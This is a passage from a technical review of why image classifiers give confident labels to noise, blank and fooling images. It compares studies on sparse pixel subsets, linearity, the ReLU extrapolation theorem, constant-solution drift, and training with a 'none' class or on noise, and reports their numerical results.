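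They argue that a network that had properly learned an object's overall structure should be less confident in images with many pairs of fox ears or endless rows of remote-control buttons, which rarely appear in photographs. Instead, each copy seems to count as further evidence for the class. They conclude that these networks tend to learn low-level and mid-level features more than global structure.

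The size of the drop is hard to interpret because confidence near 100% barely changes even when the logits change a good deal. With 1,000 classes and all the other logits equal, a top logit 16 above the rest gives 99.99% confidence, and one 13 above gives 99.8%. Removing copies could therefore take away nearly a fifth of the lead and lower confidence by less than a quarter of a percentage point. Measuring logits would have shown how much each copy adds. The test also covers only patterned images, since static has no repeated elements to remove.

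### Overinterpretation

If a cue alone can produce a confident label, it should be possible to delete most of a real photograph without changing the label. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) tested this on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*. They say a classifier "overinterprets" when it finds strong evidence for a class in parts of an image that mean nothing to people.

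The method looks for a sufficient input subset, a minimal set of pixels that keeps the classifier's confidence above a threshold when every other pixel is set to a neutral value. The neutral value is the dataset mean, so the reduced image is a few original pixels on a background of the mean colour.

1. Start with a photograph and the class that the network gives it.
2. Mask each remaining pixel in turn, and find the one whose loss does least damage to the confidence in that class.
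3. Mask that pixel permanently, and repeat until none are left.
4. Put pixels back in reverse order, most important first, until the confidence reaches the threshold.

This would take about four billion runs of the network on an ImageNet picture, so for those pictures Carter and colleagues used gradients to rank the pixels and masked 100 at a time.

For CIFAR-10 photographs that the networks had classified with at least 99% confidence, an average of 2.2% to 2.5% of the pixels (about 22 to 26 out of 1,024) was enough to keep the networks' confidence at 99%. On ImageNet, the network Inception v3 needed 9.1% of the pixels for 90% confidence. Carter and colleagues also kept exactly 5% of the pixels in every CIFAR-10 image and measured accuracy over the whole test set.

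| CIFAR-10 accuracy | ResNet20 | ResNet18 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full images | 92.5% | 95.2% | 93.7% |
| Same network, selected 5% of pixels | 92.5% | 94.8% | 93.3% |
| Same network, random 5% of pixels | 10.0% | 10.1% | 10.0% |
| New network trained on selected 5% | 92.5% | 95.0% | 92.6% |
| New network trained on random 5% | 50.3% | 51.3% | 53.7% |

The original networks were on average 1.2 to 3.5 percentage points more confident on the selected pixels than on the full photographs. Four people who saw 100 of these images, with only 5% of the pixels kept, named the right class 19.2% of the time, where guessing would give 10%. Their accuracy rose to 40.0% with 30% of the pixels and 68.2% with half. People classify about 94% of the full images correctly.

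Overconfidence alone does not account for the small subsets. After Carter and colleagues rescaled the logits so that confidence matched accuracy more closely, the two residual networks still needed only 2.9% and 3.5% of the pixels. A network trained to withstand adversarial perturbations also gave confident labels to sparse subsets.

The accuracy in the second row of the table could hardly have changed, because the search chose pixels to preserve the network's own answer, right or wrong. Carter and colleagues therefore trained new networks on the selected pixels, and these did well on selected pixels from test images. They take this as proof that the subsets carry real statistical signals.

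Their cross-tests suggest another reading, that the choice of pixels may itself reveal the label, because the selecting network used the whole test photograph to choose them. ResNet20 scores 92.5% on full photographs, but a new ResNet20 trained and tested on pixels selected by ResNet18 scored 94.9%. ResNet18 trained and tested on ResNet20's pixels scored 92.5%, below its usual 95.2%. In each case the new network's accuracy was close to the usual accuracy of the network that had selected the pixels.

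Random selection avoids this problem. New networks trained on a random 10% of the pixels in each ImageNet image still reached 64.5% accuracy with Inception v3 and 55.7% with ResNet-50, across 1,000 classes. This is good evidence that sparse pixels hold plenty of information about the class. But it also makes such pixels harder to describe as nonsense, because scattered samples of a whole photograph keep its rough layout and colours, and a network might use those even where people cannot.

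The selected ImageNet pixels often lay outside the object. For a pizza, they followed the plate and the table, and for a giant panda they included bamboo. They generally clustered along the image borders, though some of that clustering may come from the search method. On CIFAR-10, the gradient-based search also favoured the edges. But when Carter and colleagues rechecked one network using the slower search with ties broken at random, it favoured the centre.

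Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, applied another search to 15 ImageNet networks, including recent ones with more than a billion weights. They required only that the remaining pixels keep the original top label, at any confidence. The average subset ranged from 5% of the image for a large ConvNeXt network to 25% for Inception-ResNet V2. They note that earlier tests of their method almost always found subsets on or overlapping the object, unlike Carter and colleagues' pizza and panda examples.

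Subset sizes are upper limits, since a better search might find smaller subsets. Inception v3 needed about 24% of the image in Kelly and colleagues' test but only 9% in Carter and colleagues', even though the second test required 90% confidence. The two groups used different photographs and possibly different trained weights, but the search method probably explains much of the gap. Carter and colleagues found smaller subsets for misclassified images than for correctly classified ones, while Kelly and colleagues found slightly larger ones.

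The largest networks can label an image from a small subset of its pixels, which Kelly and colleagues suspect may be a sign of overfitting. But those networks were also among the most accurate, and a network that recognises a peacock from a fragment could simply be good at recognising peacocks. A small subset shows that the network does not need the rest of the picture, but judging whether those pixels are a poor reason for the label requires looking at them.

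The link from these reduced photographs to fooling images is also incomplete. Kumano and colleagues needed only five freely chosen pixels on a black canvas to get 99% confidence from a CIFAR-10 network. Finding 22 pixels in a real photograph of a cat that keep the label "cat" may therefore depend as much on the power of the search as on anything specific to cats. A useful control would search the same photograph for pixels that the network labels "truck". If these subsets were just as small, the pixels would not need to carry any real evidence for their class.

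### Whether the fault lies in the data

A defender of ordinary training can accept all of this and argue that the problem is in the photographs. If bamboo appears in most panda pictures and in few others, it predicts pandas, and a classifier that ignored it would discard useful information. Carter and colleagues largely agree. They say that the sparse patterns are statistically valid in the benchmarks and that changes to training cannot replace better data.

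Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, provide the clearest support. They grouped ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes and separated the objects from their backgrounds. Networks trained on backgrounds alone reached about 40% to 50% accuracy on test images, compared with 11% for guessing. A network trained instead on objects pasted onto random backgrounds was about 15% accurate on backgrounds alone, and it was 17.3 percentage points better than an ordinary network at naming objects on mismatched backgrounds. Changing the training data was therefore enough to remove most of the reliance on backgrounds, even though the training objective was still p(y|x).

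Their comparison of networks is also evidence against a strong version of Nguyen and colleagues' hypothesis. Among networks trained on the nine classes, replacing a matching background with a random one lowered accuracy by 22 percentage points for the least accurate network and 13 for the most accurate. More accurate discriminative networks seem to learn more about the object itself, even though the training objective doesn't require it.

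The reply is that the training objective matters even when the data stay the same. Jacobsen and colleagues kept the planted pixel in the training set and changed the objective. Their reversible network's output consists of the logits and a remainder. They trained a second classifier to predict the label from the remainder, and trained the main network to prevent this, which pushed information about the class into the logits. On images without the pixel, the error was 34.7%, compared with 57.1% for ordinary cross-entropy. This is still far above the roughly 1% that is normal for MNIST.

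Li and colleagues compared ordinary classifiers with generative ones, which learn p(x|y), the distribution of inputs in each class, and then apply Bayes' rule. One of their tests, Waterbirds, uses pictures of land and water birds on backgrounds that usually match the bird. The two kinds of classifier were trained on the same pictures, but on the hardest combination of bird and background, the ordinary classifier was 32.2% accurate and the generative one 79.4%. The generative image model was about 15 times larger than the smallest ordinary network, but making the ordinary networks larger did not help.

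For online comments, both versions had the same design and number of weights, so size cannot explain the researchers' result. Accuracy on the hardest group was 35.7% for the ordinary classifier, p(y|x), and 61.4% for the generative one, p(x|y). This may be because the ordinary classifier's gradients soon faded for comments that a misleading cue already classified correctly, while the generative classifier's stayed strong. But the generative classifier was less accurate overall on familiar comments (79.8% versus 91.4%), and in a simulation with a less reliable main feature, the generative method did worse on both familiar and unfamiliar data. Li and colleagues conclude that neither approach is always better.

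These experiments used real photographs, digits and comments with misleading cues, so they bear only indirectly on blank images and noise. The example with two bell curves is a more direct answer to the objection. Its data contain no accidental cue and the classifier has the exact posterior, so a better dataset of the same two classes could not improve it, yet it is still almost certain at x = 10. Bamboo may be a valid sign of a panda in photographs, but not in an image where a search has placed bamboo alone.

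## The view that confidence grows by extrapolation far from the training data

In the example with two bell curves, the log odds were 2x, so the classifier's confidence grew as x moved further from the data. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that neural networks do something similar with images because they consist of parts that behave almost linearly. A linear score never levels off, so if moving an image in some direction raises the score for "lion", moving it twice as far raises the score twice as much, even if the result no longer looks like a photograph.

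On this view, growing confidence far from the training data is a side effect of making networks easy to train. A common component, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), passes positive numbers on unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Engineers favour such units because nearly linear parts are easier to optimise. Even networks of S-shaped sigmoid units need tuning to stay mostly on the straight part of the curve.

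### Many small changes in the same direction

Take a linear classifier with weights w, and add a perturbation η to the image x. The score changes from w·x to w·x + w·η. If no pixel may change by more than ε, the largest increase comes from moving every pixel by exactly ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative. The score then rises by

w·η = ε Σ|wᵢ| = εmn

where n is the number of pixels and m is the average size of a weight. The limit ε applies to each pixel separately and does not depend on the size of the image, but the total grows with the number of pixels.

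Suppose a linear classifier separates two classes of 28 by 28 images, which have 784 pixels, and has an average weight size of 0.05 and no bias. The blank image is the zero input, which is mean grey if the network normalises its pixels. Its score is 0, so the confidence is 50%. Moving each pixel by 0.25 in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by 784 × 0.05 × 0.25 = 9.8, giving a confidence of 99.99%.

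The score can rise less from a black canvas, because the pixels can only get brighter and brightening a pixel raises the score only where its weight is positive. If the weights are evenly split between positive and negative, the score can rise about half as much. It then reaches 4.9, and the confidence is still 99.3%.

Random changes of the same size have little effect because they mostly cancel out. If every weight has size 0.05 and each pixel moves up or down by 0.25 at random, the score typically moves by only 0.25 × 0.05 × √784 = 0.35, which gives a confidence of about 59%. The optimised pattern changes each pixel by the same amount but moves the score 28 times as far. On this account, unoptimised noise needs much larger pixel values to produce a confident label.

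The example assumes a fixed average weight. Weights may be smaller in networks that take larger images, so the effect need not grow in proportion to the number of pixels.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested whether a deep network behaves linearly by adding positive and negative multiples of one perturbation to an image of a handwritten 4 and plotting the ten logits. They used a maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several weighted sums. The plotted logits followed nearly straight segments and became extreme as the image stopped resembling a digit. This is direct evidence of linearity, but the test used only one digit and did not start from a blank image.

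The account may also explain why a second network often gives a fooling image the same label as the first. If both networks approximate the linear classifier learned from the same pictures, both respond to the same directions. Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial digits for a maxout network and gave them to two simpler models. When softmax regression, a linear classifier, was also wrong, it chose the maxout network's wrong digit 84.6% of the time. A radial basis function (RBF) network, which scores an input by how close it is to certain reference points, did so in 54.3% of the cases where it was also wrong. That is still far above chance, since there are nine wrong digits to choose from. Either the RBF network is partly linear too, as they believe, or linearity is not the only reason for the agreement.

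### Tests on Gaussian noise

If scores are roughly linear, noise with large enough values should get confident labels without any search. Goodfellow and colleagues generated 10,000 noise images for classifiers trained on MNIST and 1,000 for one trained on CIFAR-10, drawing each value from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. They again counted any confidence above 50% as an error.

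| Classifier | Trained on | Error rate on noise | Average confidence on errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxout network with softmax | MNIST | 98.35% | 92.8% |
| Maxout network with separate sigmoid outputs | MNIST | 68% | 87.9% |
| Softmax regression | MNIST | 59.8% | 70.8% |
| RBF network | MNIST | 0% | no errors |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 93.4% | 84.4% |

The version with sigmoid outputs gives each digit its own probability, and these need not sum to one, so it could have rejected all ten digits every time. It did so for only about a third of the noise images. The problem also occurs in softmax regression, so it does not require a deep network. Linearity alone does not explain why the maxout network made so many more errors than the fully linear model, though the maxout network's logits may have been larger.

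The distribution of labels was very uneven. Of the maxout network's errors on MNIST-sized noise, 45.3% were labeled 5 and none were labeled 8. On CIFAR-10, 49.7% were labeled frog, and none were labeled airplane, automobile, horse, ship or truck.

The single gradient step described earlier could produce the labels that never appeared on unadjusted noise. Every attempt at "truck" succeeded, and even "airplane" took about four attempts on average. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that the long evolutionary searches of Nguyen and colleagues were unnecessary, except perhaps on ImageNet. They also concluded that the regular patterns in those images came from the way the search encoded them. They warned that a single step may work less well with more classes, because it can raise the score of the wrong class.

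Only about a third of the noise values fall between 0 and 1, the range of MNIST pixels, so most of them could not occur in an image file. A typical sample is also about as far from black as a plain white image, which is the valid image farthest from black. These error rates therefore do not show how often static from a camera would fool a classifier.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) tested noise that stays in the valid range. Half of the noise images were made by shuffling the pixels of training images and half by drawing each pixel value uniformly between 0 and 1. All were then blurred and their contrast stretched. The paper also tested noise optimised with 200 gradient steps, which could change each pixel by up to 0.3 in total. The table gives the average confidence in the top class for ordinary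 networks. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

| Trained on | Genuine test images | Noise | Optimised noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.1% | 46.3% | 100.0% |
| SVHN | 98.0% | 72.0% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | 82.5% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.1% | 61.4% | 100.0% |

The MNIST network's 46.3% is far below the maxout network's figure for noise with out-of-range pixel values. Those invalid values probably explain part of the difference, though the networks and the texture of the noise also differed. The CIFAR-10 network was usually confident about unoptimised noise, and optimising the noise brought all four networks to near certainty.

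### The theorem for ReLU networks

Hein and colleagues also proved that ReLU networks become arbitrarily confident far from the data. For almost every input x, there is a class k for which

p(k | sx) → 1 as s → ∞

where s is a number that multiplies every value in the input. The proof follows the input outwards along a straight line.

1. Each ReLU either passes its input on or outputs zero. As long as this on-off pattern stays the same, the whole network reduces to one linear formula for the logits, Vx + a, with fixed V and a.
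2. A finite network has a finite number of patterns. They divide the space of inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions, all of them convex, so a straight line that leaves a region cannot enter it again.
3. Increasing s moves the input along a straight line away from the origin. The line can change regions only finitely often, so beyond some value of s it stays in one region for good.
4. In that last region, the lead of class k over class j is s(vₖ − vⱼ)·x + (aₖ − aⱼ), where vₖ is the row of V for class k. For the class with the largest vₖ·x, the first term grows without limit and the second stays fixed, so softmax gives that class a probability approaching 1.

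For example, if the lead in a two-class problem is 0.5s − 3, the confidence is 88% at s = 10 and 99.999% at s = 30.

The theorem requires that no region has two classes with identical rows in V, a condition that Hein and colleagues consider very mild. The theorem covers convolutional and residual networks, as well as max and average pooling. It holds for any weights that meet the condition, trained or not. Dividing all the logits by a constant, a common correction for overconfidence, slows the growth of confidence but does not stop it.

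*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) gives a related result for fully connected ReLU networks with far more weights than they need. After training by gradient descent, their predictions converge to linear functions along any direction from the origin. So the linearity that Goodfellow and colleagues treat as an approximation near the data becomes exact, or nearly so, far from the origin.

RBF networks do the opposite. In the version that Hein and colleagues analyse, the logit for class k is

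fₖ(x) = Σ cₖₗ exp(−γ‖x − xₗ‖²)

where the sum runs over the training images xₗ, each with a coefficient cₖₗ for the class, and γ sets how quickly an image's influence fades with distance. Far from all training images every term is close to zero, so the logits are nearly equal and each of the K classes gets a probability near 1/K. Every probability is within δ of 1/K once the distance r to the nearest training image satisfies

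r² ≥ (1/γ) ln(A / ln(1 + Kδ))

where A is the largest total difference between the coefficients of two classes. With ten classes, γ = 0.1 and A = 100, every class gets between 9% and 11% once r exceeds 8.3.

The RBF network that Goodfellow and colleagues tested had low confidence even on ordinary test digits, averaging 60.6%. It mislabelled 55.4% of adversarial digits, but its average confidence on those mistakes was 1.2%. (It scored each of the ten digit classes separately, so its confidence could fall below 10%.) Goodfellow and colleagues also tried to build deeper networks of this kind, but every version that resisted perturbations failed to fit its training data well. The contrast with more linear networks supports the linear account, though the RBF network was also a much weaker classifier.

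### How far the theorem reaches

Hein and colleagues point out that the theorem needs inputs of unlimited size, whereas pixel values have a minimum and a maximum. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, show how much this limit matters. They multiplied uniform noise by 10,000 and set a confidence cut-off that 95% of genuine images passed. For ordinary networks trained on five datasets, between 99.4% and 100% of the scaled noise passed. When they instead used images with valid pixel values, a mixture of noise and pictures from other datasets, the average share that passed ranged from 10.9% for the MNIST network to 77.2% for the CIFAR-100 network.

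Scaling can still help find valid images that fool a network. Hein and colleagues multiplied uniform noise by the smallest factor that gave 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for MNIST, 28.1 for SVHN, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 9.9 for CIFAR-100. They then moved the values back into the range from 0 to 1, and the networks still gave more than 95% confidence on at least 98.7% of the images for each dataset.

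The theorem does not explain this second result, because cutting off the high values moves the image off the straight line in the proof. Multiplying uniform noise by 8.1 and setting every value above 1 to 1 also puts about 88% of the values at the maximum. A typical image in the CIFAR-10 test was therefore mostly white, with scattered darker or coloured dots, and looked more like a nearly blank image than like static.

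The theorem is even less useful for explaining confident labels on blank images. A black image is a zero input if the network receives raw pixel values, and a mean-grey image is a zero input if the values are normalised. Multiplying zero by any number gives zero, so scaling these inputs cannot produce a confident label. A normalised black image is not zero, but scaling it up makes it darker than black, which no image can be.

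The theorem also doesn't cover some modern networks, because they are not piecewise linear. ViT-B/16, for example, uses layer normalisation, which rescales a list of features to a standard average and spread. Rashid and colleagues note that the rescaled values stay within fixed limits, so the logits can't grow without limit.

Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, proved that a single layer normalisation anywhere in an infinitely wide network keeps its average prediction bounded for every input. The average is taken over random starting weights, after training to convergence. Without layer normalisation, some training sets make this average grow without limit. In experiments with small networks fitted to one-dimensional curves, the predictions of plain ReLU networks continued in a straight line beyond the data, while those of networks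 with layer normalisation soon levelled off.

Gupta and colleagues found ViT-B/16 the easiest of their three networks to fool with directly encoded noise and with SPOOF, though not with CPPN patterns. It should have been hard to fool if unlimited growth were the main cause of fooling images. Limiting the logits gives little protection because high confidence does not require large ones. In the "lion" example, a lead of 12 was enough for 99.4% confidence. A network that is ever this confident about a photograph must be able to produce a comparable lead, so its limits do not rule out the same confidence in an empty image.

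This counts against the theorem as an explanation of fooling images, but much less against the argument about many small changes. That argument requires the score to be roughly linear only over the distance the search covers. The tests on ViT-B/16 did not measure whether the score was roughly linear over that distance.

### Predictions that drift toward a constant

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, report what looks like the opposite pattern. As inputs become less like the training data, they find, a network's output tends to approach the best answer it could give without seeing the input at all. They call this the optimal constant solution:

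f* = argmin (1/N) Σ L(f, yᵢ)

where L is the training cost, the sum runs over the N training labels, and f is a single output used for every input. For an ordinary classifier, this constant is the share of each class in the training data. With ten equally common classes it is 10% for each, the answer one would want for an empty image.

The experiments tested the idea on seven image datasets and one set of product reviews, with three loss functions. The image models were convolutional networks and the text model was a transformer. The unfamiliar inputs included corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs, as well as sketches and artistic renditions of ImageNet classes.

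They measured unfamiliarity by training a simple classifier to tell the new inputs from the training data. Its score is 0.5 if it cannot tell the two sets apart and 1 if it separates them perfectly. When the network being studied was itself a classifier, they measured its output's distance from the constant answer as a Kullback-Leibler divergence. For ten equally common classes, this divergence is 0 for an even split and ln 10, about 2.3, for complete certainty.

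Over five training runs per setting, the distance generally fell as the inputs became less familiar. Kang and colleagues show this trend in graphs but do not summarize its strength in one number.

Kang and colleagues attribute the constant answer to how the network processes unfamiliar inputs. Training shapes each layer's weights to respond to a small set of feature patterns. Unfamiliar inputs match these patterns less well, so their features shrink in the later layers and the biases increasingly determine the output. When they calculated what several networks would output if the features near the end were exactly zero, the result was close to the constant answer. They saw similar behaviour in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, and in smaller networks with and without layer normalisation.

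Small logits always give nearly even softmax probabilities, so in classifiers the pattern could simply reflect outputs shrinking towards zero. Networks that predict a number together with its uncertainty are a better test, because their constant answer has a large uncertainty. Their predicted uncertainty did rise on unfamiliar inputs.

Kang and colleagues used this tendency towards a constant answer by training a network to predict rewards of 1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With ten classes, any given label earns −3.5 on average, so a network that always predicts the average rewards will decline. The network declined more often as they added noise to CIFAR-10 photographs.

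The evidence from product reviews is weaker than it looks because Kang and colleagues kept only the unfamiliar examples that the network had misclassified, to make the shift larger. Even on familiar data, classifiers tend to be less confident when they are wrong, and AlexNet showed this pattern, so the selection favours the hypothesis.

The main tests also did not include blank images or pure noise, and other results suggest that the drift is not reliable on such images. In tests by Kumano and colleagues, two CIFAR-10 networks labelled plain grey "ship" with 81% confidence, far above 10%. Kang and colleagues themselves report an exception in a network that estimates age from photographs of faces. Its output approached the constant when they blurred the pictures but moved away from it when they added impulse noise. With the noise, the features grew instead of shrinking, and the estimated ages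 rose. Kang and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

### Whether the two results conflict

The theorem and the drift toward a constant are compatible because they concern different kinds of distance. Hein and colleagues consider inputs whose values grow without limit. Kang and colleagues measure distance by a score for how easily a simple classifier can tell new inputs from the training data, mostly using pictures within the normal range of brightness. That score cannot exceed 1, and it does not increase just because an input gets larger.

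A single network can show both behaviours. Kang and colleagues' theoretical analysis covers ReLU networks without biases, on inputs of limited length. Multiplying such a network's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. If an unfamiliar input gives one of two classes a lead of 0.01, the confidence is barely above 50%, as the drift would suggest. Multiplying that input by 1,000 raises the lead to 10 and the confidence to 99.995%, consistent with the theorem.

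The results do conflict if each is treated as a general rule about unfamiliar images, but the measurements by Hein and colleagues support neither rule. Their CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 94.9% on its own test images and between 73.8% and 80.0% on four other sets of photographs. Confidence fell, as Kang and colleagues predict, but stayed well above 10%. However, the network's average confidence on noise was 82.5%, higher than on any of the four other sets. The MNIST network was less confident on noise than on handwritten letters, pictures of clothing or grey versions of CIFAR-10 photographs, which is closer to what Kang and colleagues predict.

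Neither tendency predicts what a search will find. When Kang and colleagues gave an MNIST classifier adversarial digits, its outputs were further from the constant and its features were larger than for ordinary digits. They suggest that the optimisation that produces adversarial digits may align the features more closely with the network's weights. The perturbation in the linear account also works by alignment, matching the sign of every weight. A network could therefore be unsure about nearly all noise images and still be confident about the few that a search finds.

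## The view that the classifier was never allowed to answer "none of these"

An ImageNet classifier has to divide 100% of its confidence among 1,000 classes, whatever image it receives. On the closed-set view, a score of 99% for "lion" on an image of static means that the image almost certainly shows a lion if it shows any of the 1,000 classes, which leaves open whether it shows any of them.

Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, write the difference as an equation. With K classes,

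p(y|x) = p(y|x, in) p(in|x) + (1/K)(1 − p(in|x))

where p(in|x) is the probability that the image is of the kind the classifier was built for. The second term assumes that any other image carries no information about the label, so each class gets 1/K. An ordinary softmax classifier supplies only p(y|x, in). Suppose it gives "lion" 99.4%, but the image has only a 1% chance of belonging to any of the 1,000 classes. The full probability of "lion" is then 0.994 × 0.01 + 0.001 × 0.99, or about 1.1%, and both figures can be correct.

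The lack of a "none of these" option explains why a high softmax value need not mean that an object is present, but not why the value is high. Someone who had to say which of 1,000 things a patch of static shows would have no idea, and softmax can express that by giving each class 0.1%. Something else must favour one class, such as a learned cue or a score that keeps growing as inputs get further from the data. If the missing option is the problem, a network that has learned when to reject an image should stop labelling static with confidence.

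### Separate yes-or-no outputs

The simplest way to allow rejection is to replace softmax with one sigmoid output per class:

pₖ = 1 / (1 + exp(−oₖ))

A network with sigmoid outputs can give every class a score close to zero, but the one that Goodfellow and colleagues tested still classified about two-thirds of their noise images as digits. The softmax version did so for nearly all of them, so the output format explains at most part of the problem.

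The remaining errors are probably due to the training data. Every MNIST image shows exactly one digit, so the correct answer always contains one "yes" and nine "no"s. The output for "3" is trained to be low for the other nine digits, but the network is never trained to make all ten outputs low at once, although it can. A defender of the closed-set view can therefore argue that a fair test must also include examples of "none of these".

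### Retraining with a class for fooling images

Nguyen and colleagues anticipated this reply and tested it. They evolved CPPN images that fooled a network, added them to the training set as an extra class, trained a new network on the enlarged set, and then tried to evolve images that would fool the new network.

"Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled" describes retraining an ImageNet classifier with a 1,001st class of 9,000 fooling images, about seven times as many as in an ordinary class. When the search for fooling images was repeated on the retrained network, the median confidence was 11.7%, down from 88.1% on the original. The error rate on ordinary photographs stayed at 42.6%. Retraining did not prevent fooling when the fooling class was the same size as the others.

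The new network may have learned to recognise a style of image more than the absence of an object. Nguyen and colleagues showed it 70 recognisable CPPN images from Picbreeder, and it put 45 of them in the fooling class. They count these labels as correct because the images do come from CPPNs, and they think the result explains why the search became harder. But people had recognised and named the objects in those images, so most of the 45 labels are wrong if the fooling class is meant for images without an object.

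The result on MNIST was the opposite. Nguyen and colleagues trained a series of 15 networks, adding the images that fooled each one to the training set of the next. By the end, fooling images made up about a quarter of the training set. The median confidence the search achieved dipped to 72.5% on the fourth network and 76.1% on the seventh, but it was 99.15% on the fifteenth. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that CPPN images are easier to tell apart from photographs than from handwritten digits.

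Gupta and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 10,000 fooling images in the extra class, retraining only the last layer. The table gives the median confidence that each search reached before and after retraining.

| Search | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPPN, original settings | 90.81% → 83.97% | 51.62% → 60.05% | 79.48% → 75.42% |
| Direct, 50,000 trials | 99.91% → 99.72% | 79.51% → 2.60% | 99.49% → 99.95% |
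| SPOOF | 96.85% → 97.24% | 98.02% → 99.72% | 99.61% → 99.99% |

Retraining did not stop SPOOF from finding fooling images. Its scores were higher after retraining, but it had 150,000 trials per class instead of 50,000, so the increase does not show that retraining made the networks easier to fool. Retraining clearly succeeded only for ResNet-50 against the direct encoding, where the share of classes counted as fooled also fell, from 96.44% to 35.40%.

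Gupta and colleagues conclude that retraining offers no meaningful resilience, but their test can't establish this because they retrained only the last layer. If the earlier layers give a fooling image and a photograph similar features, no new weights in the last layer can separate them well. The AlexNet results suggest that this limitation matters. With the same kind of search and a similar number of fooling images, the median fell by about 76 percentage points when Nguyen and colleagues trained a whole new network, but by only 7 when Gupta and colleagues retrained the last layer. Other differences between the two studies could account for some of that gap. Nobody seems to have run SPOOF, or a direct search with 50,000 trials, against an ImageNet network trained from the start with a fooling class.

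### Training for low confidence on noise

A classifier can also learn to reject an image without an extra class, by spreading its confidence evenly over the classes it has. Hein and colleagues propose a training method of this kind, which they call confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA). Half of each training batch consists of ordinary labelled images and half of noise images z. The network minimises

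(1/N) Σ −ln p(yᵢ|xᵢ) + λ E[maxₖ ln p(k|z)]

The first term is the usual cross-entropy over the N labelled images. The second is the logarithm of the network's highest class probability on a noise image, averaged over the noise. This second term is lowest when the network gives each of the K classes a probability of 1/K. Its weight, λ, is 1 in their experiments.

CEDA lowers the confidence only at the noise images that the network sees in training. A second method, adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET), searches around each noise image for the most confidently labelled neighbour and trains on that image instead:

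(1/N) Σ −ln p(yᵢ|xᵢ) + λ E[max over u of maxₖ ln p(k|u)]

Here u is any image that differs from z by at most ε at every pixel. Hein and colleagues set ε to 0.3, almost a third of the brightness range, and searched for u with 40 gradient steps per training image. They then tested the trained networks with 200 steps, the same search that had made ordinary networks nearly certain. The table shows the average top confidence after each kind of training.

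| Trained on | Even split | CEDA, noise | CEDA, optimised noise | ACET, noise | ACET, optimised noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10% | 10.0% | 10.2% | 10.0% | 16.2% |
| SVHN | 10% | 10.0% | 94.6% | 10.0% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 10.0% | 98.5% | 10.0% | 11.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1% | 1.0% | 98.5% | 1.0% | 1.3% |

Both methods trained the networks to reject ordinary noise almost perfectly, with little or no loss of accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the test error was 8.87% for the ordinary network, 8.87% with CEDA and 8.44% with ACET. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network had averaged 82.5% confidence on noise images, and training on examples of noise was enough to bring that down to an even split among the classes, with no change to the architecture. This strongly supports the closed-set view of unoptimised noise.

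The CEDA networks had learned to reject noise, but the column for optimised noise shows that on three of the four datasets they were still nearly certain about images that a search found within 0.3 of a noise image. Tests on fresh noise alone would have missed this.

Training the CIFAR-10 network to give low confidence on noise also barely changed its confidence on unfamiliar photographs. Its average confidence on CIFAR-100 images was 76.4% with ordinary training, 76.1% with CEDA and 76.4% with ACET. On SVHN's house numbers, however, ACET lowered the average from 80.0% to 26.3%. Perhaps plain digits on flat backgrounds resemble blurred noise more than photographs of animals and vehicles do.

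Another test used images that Hein and colleagues had made by scaling up uniform noise and clipping it to the valid range, which left many of them mostly white. Ordinary networks had given nearly all of these images more than 95% confidence. The networks trained with ACET had not trained on images of this kind, yet the share fell to zero for MNIST and CIFAR-100 and to 3.4% for CIFAR-10, though only to 50.2% for SVHN, a dataset of house numbers.

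### Outlier exposure

Hein and colleagues trained on noise to avoid depending on a particular set of photographs. In 2018, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich proposed outlier exposure, which instead adds a large, varied collection of real pictures from outside the classifier's task to the training data. Its added loss is the average of −ln p(k|z) over all K classes, which is also lowest when the probability is split evenly. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) reports that the two losses usually perform about the same, so the choice of images matters more than the formula.

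Rashid and colleagues compared outlier exposure with adding a "none" class, using the same 300,000 unrelated pictures to train both. The table gives the average share of other images that passed their 95% cut-off across six test sets, which include two kinds of noise. Fashion-MNIST is a set of small pictures of clothing. The last column covers energy fine-tuning, which the next part explains.

| Trained on | Ordinary network | "None" class | Outlier exposure | Energy fine-tuning |
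|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10.9% | 3.3% | 5.5% | 8.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 70.6% | 2.2% | 31.7% | 14.5% |
| SVHN | 23.7% | 2.1% | 1.7% | 7.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 51.1% | 5.7% | 11.7% | 15.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.2% | 27.5% | 60.2% | 49.4% |

The "none" class matched or beat outlier exposure on four of the five datasets. Rashid and colleagues suggest this is because the network has a separate output trained to detect unfamiliar images, while outlier exposure relies on the highest ordinary class probability to detect them. However, when they corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs, the match between confidence and accuracy worsened more with the "none" class than with outlier exposure, possibly because damaged photographs resemble the unrelated pictures.

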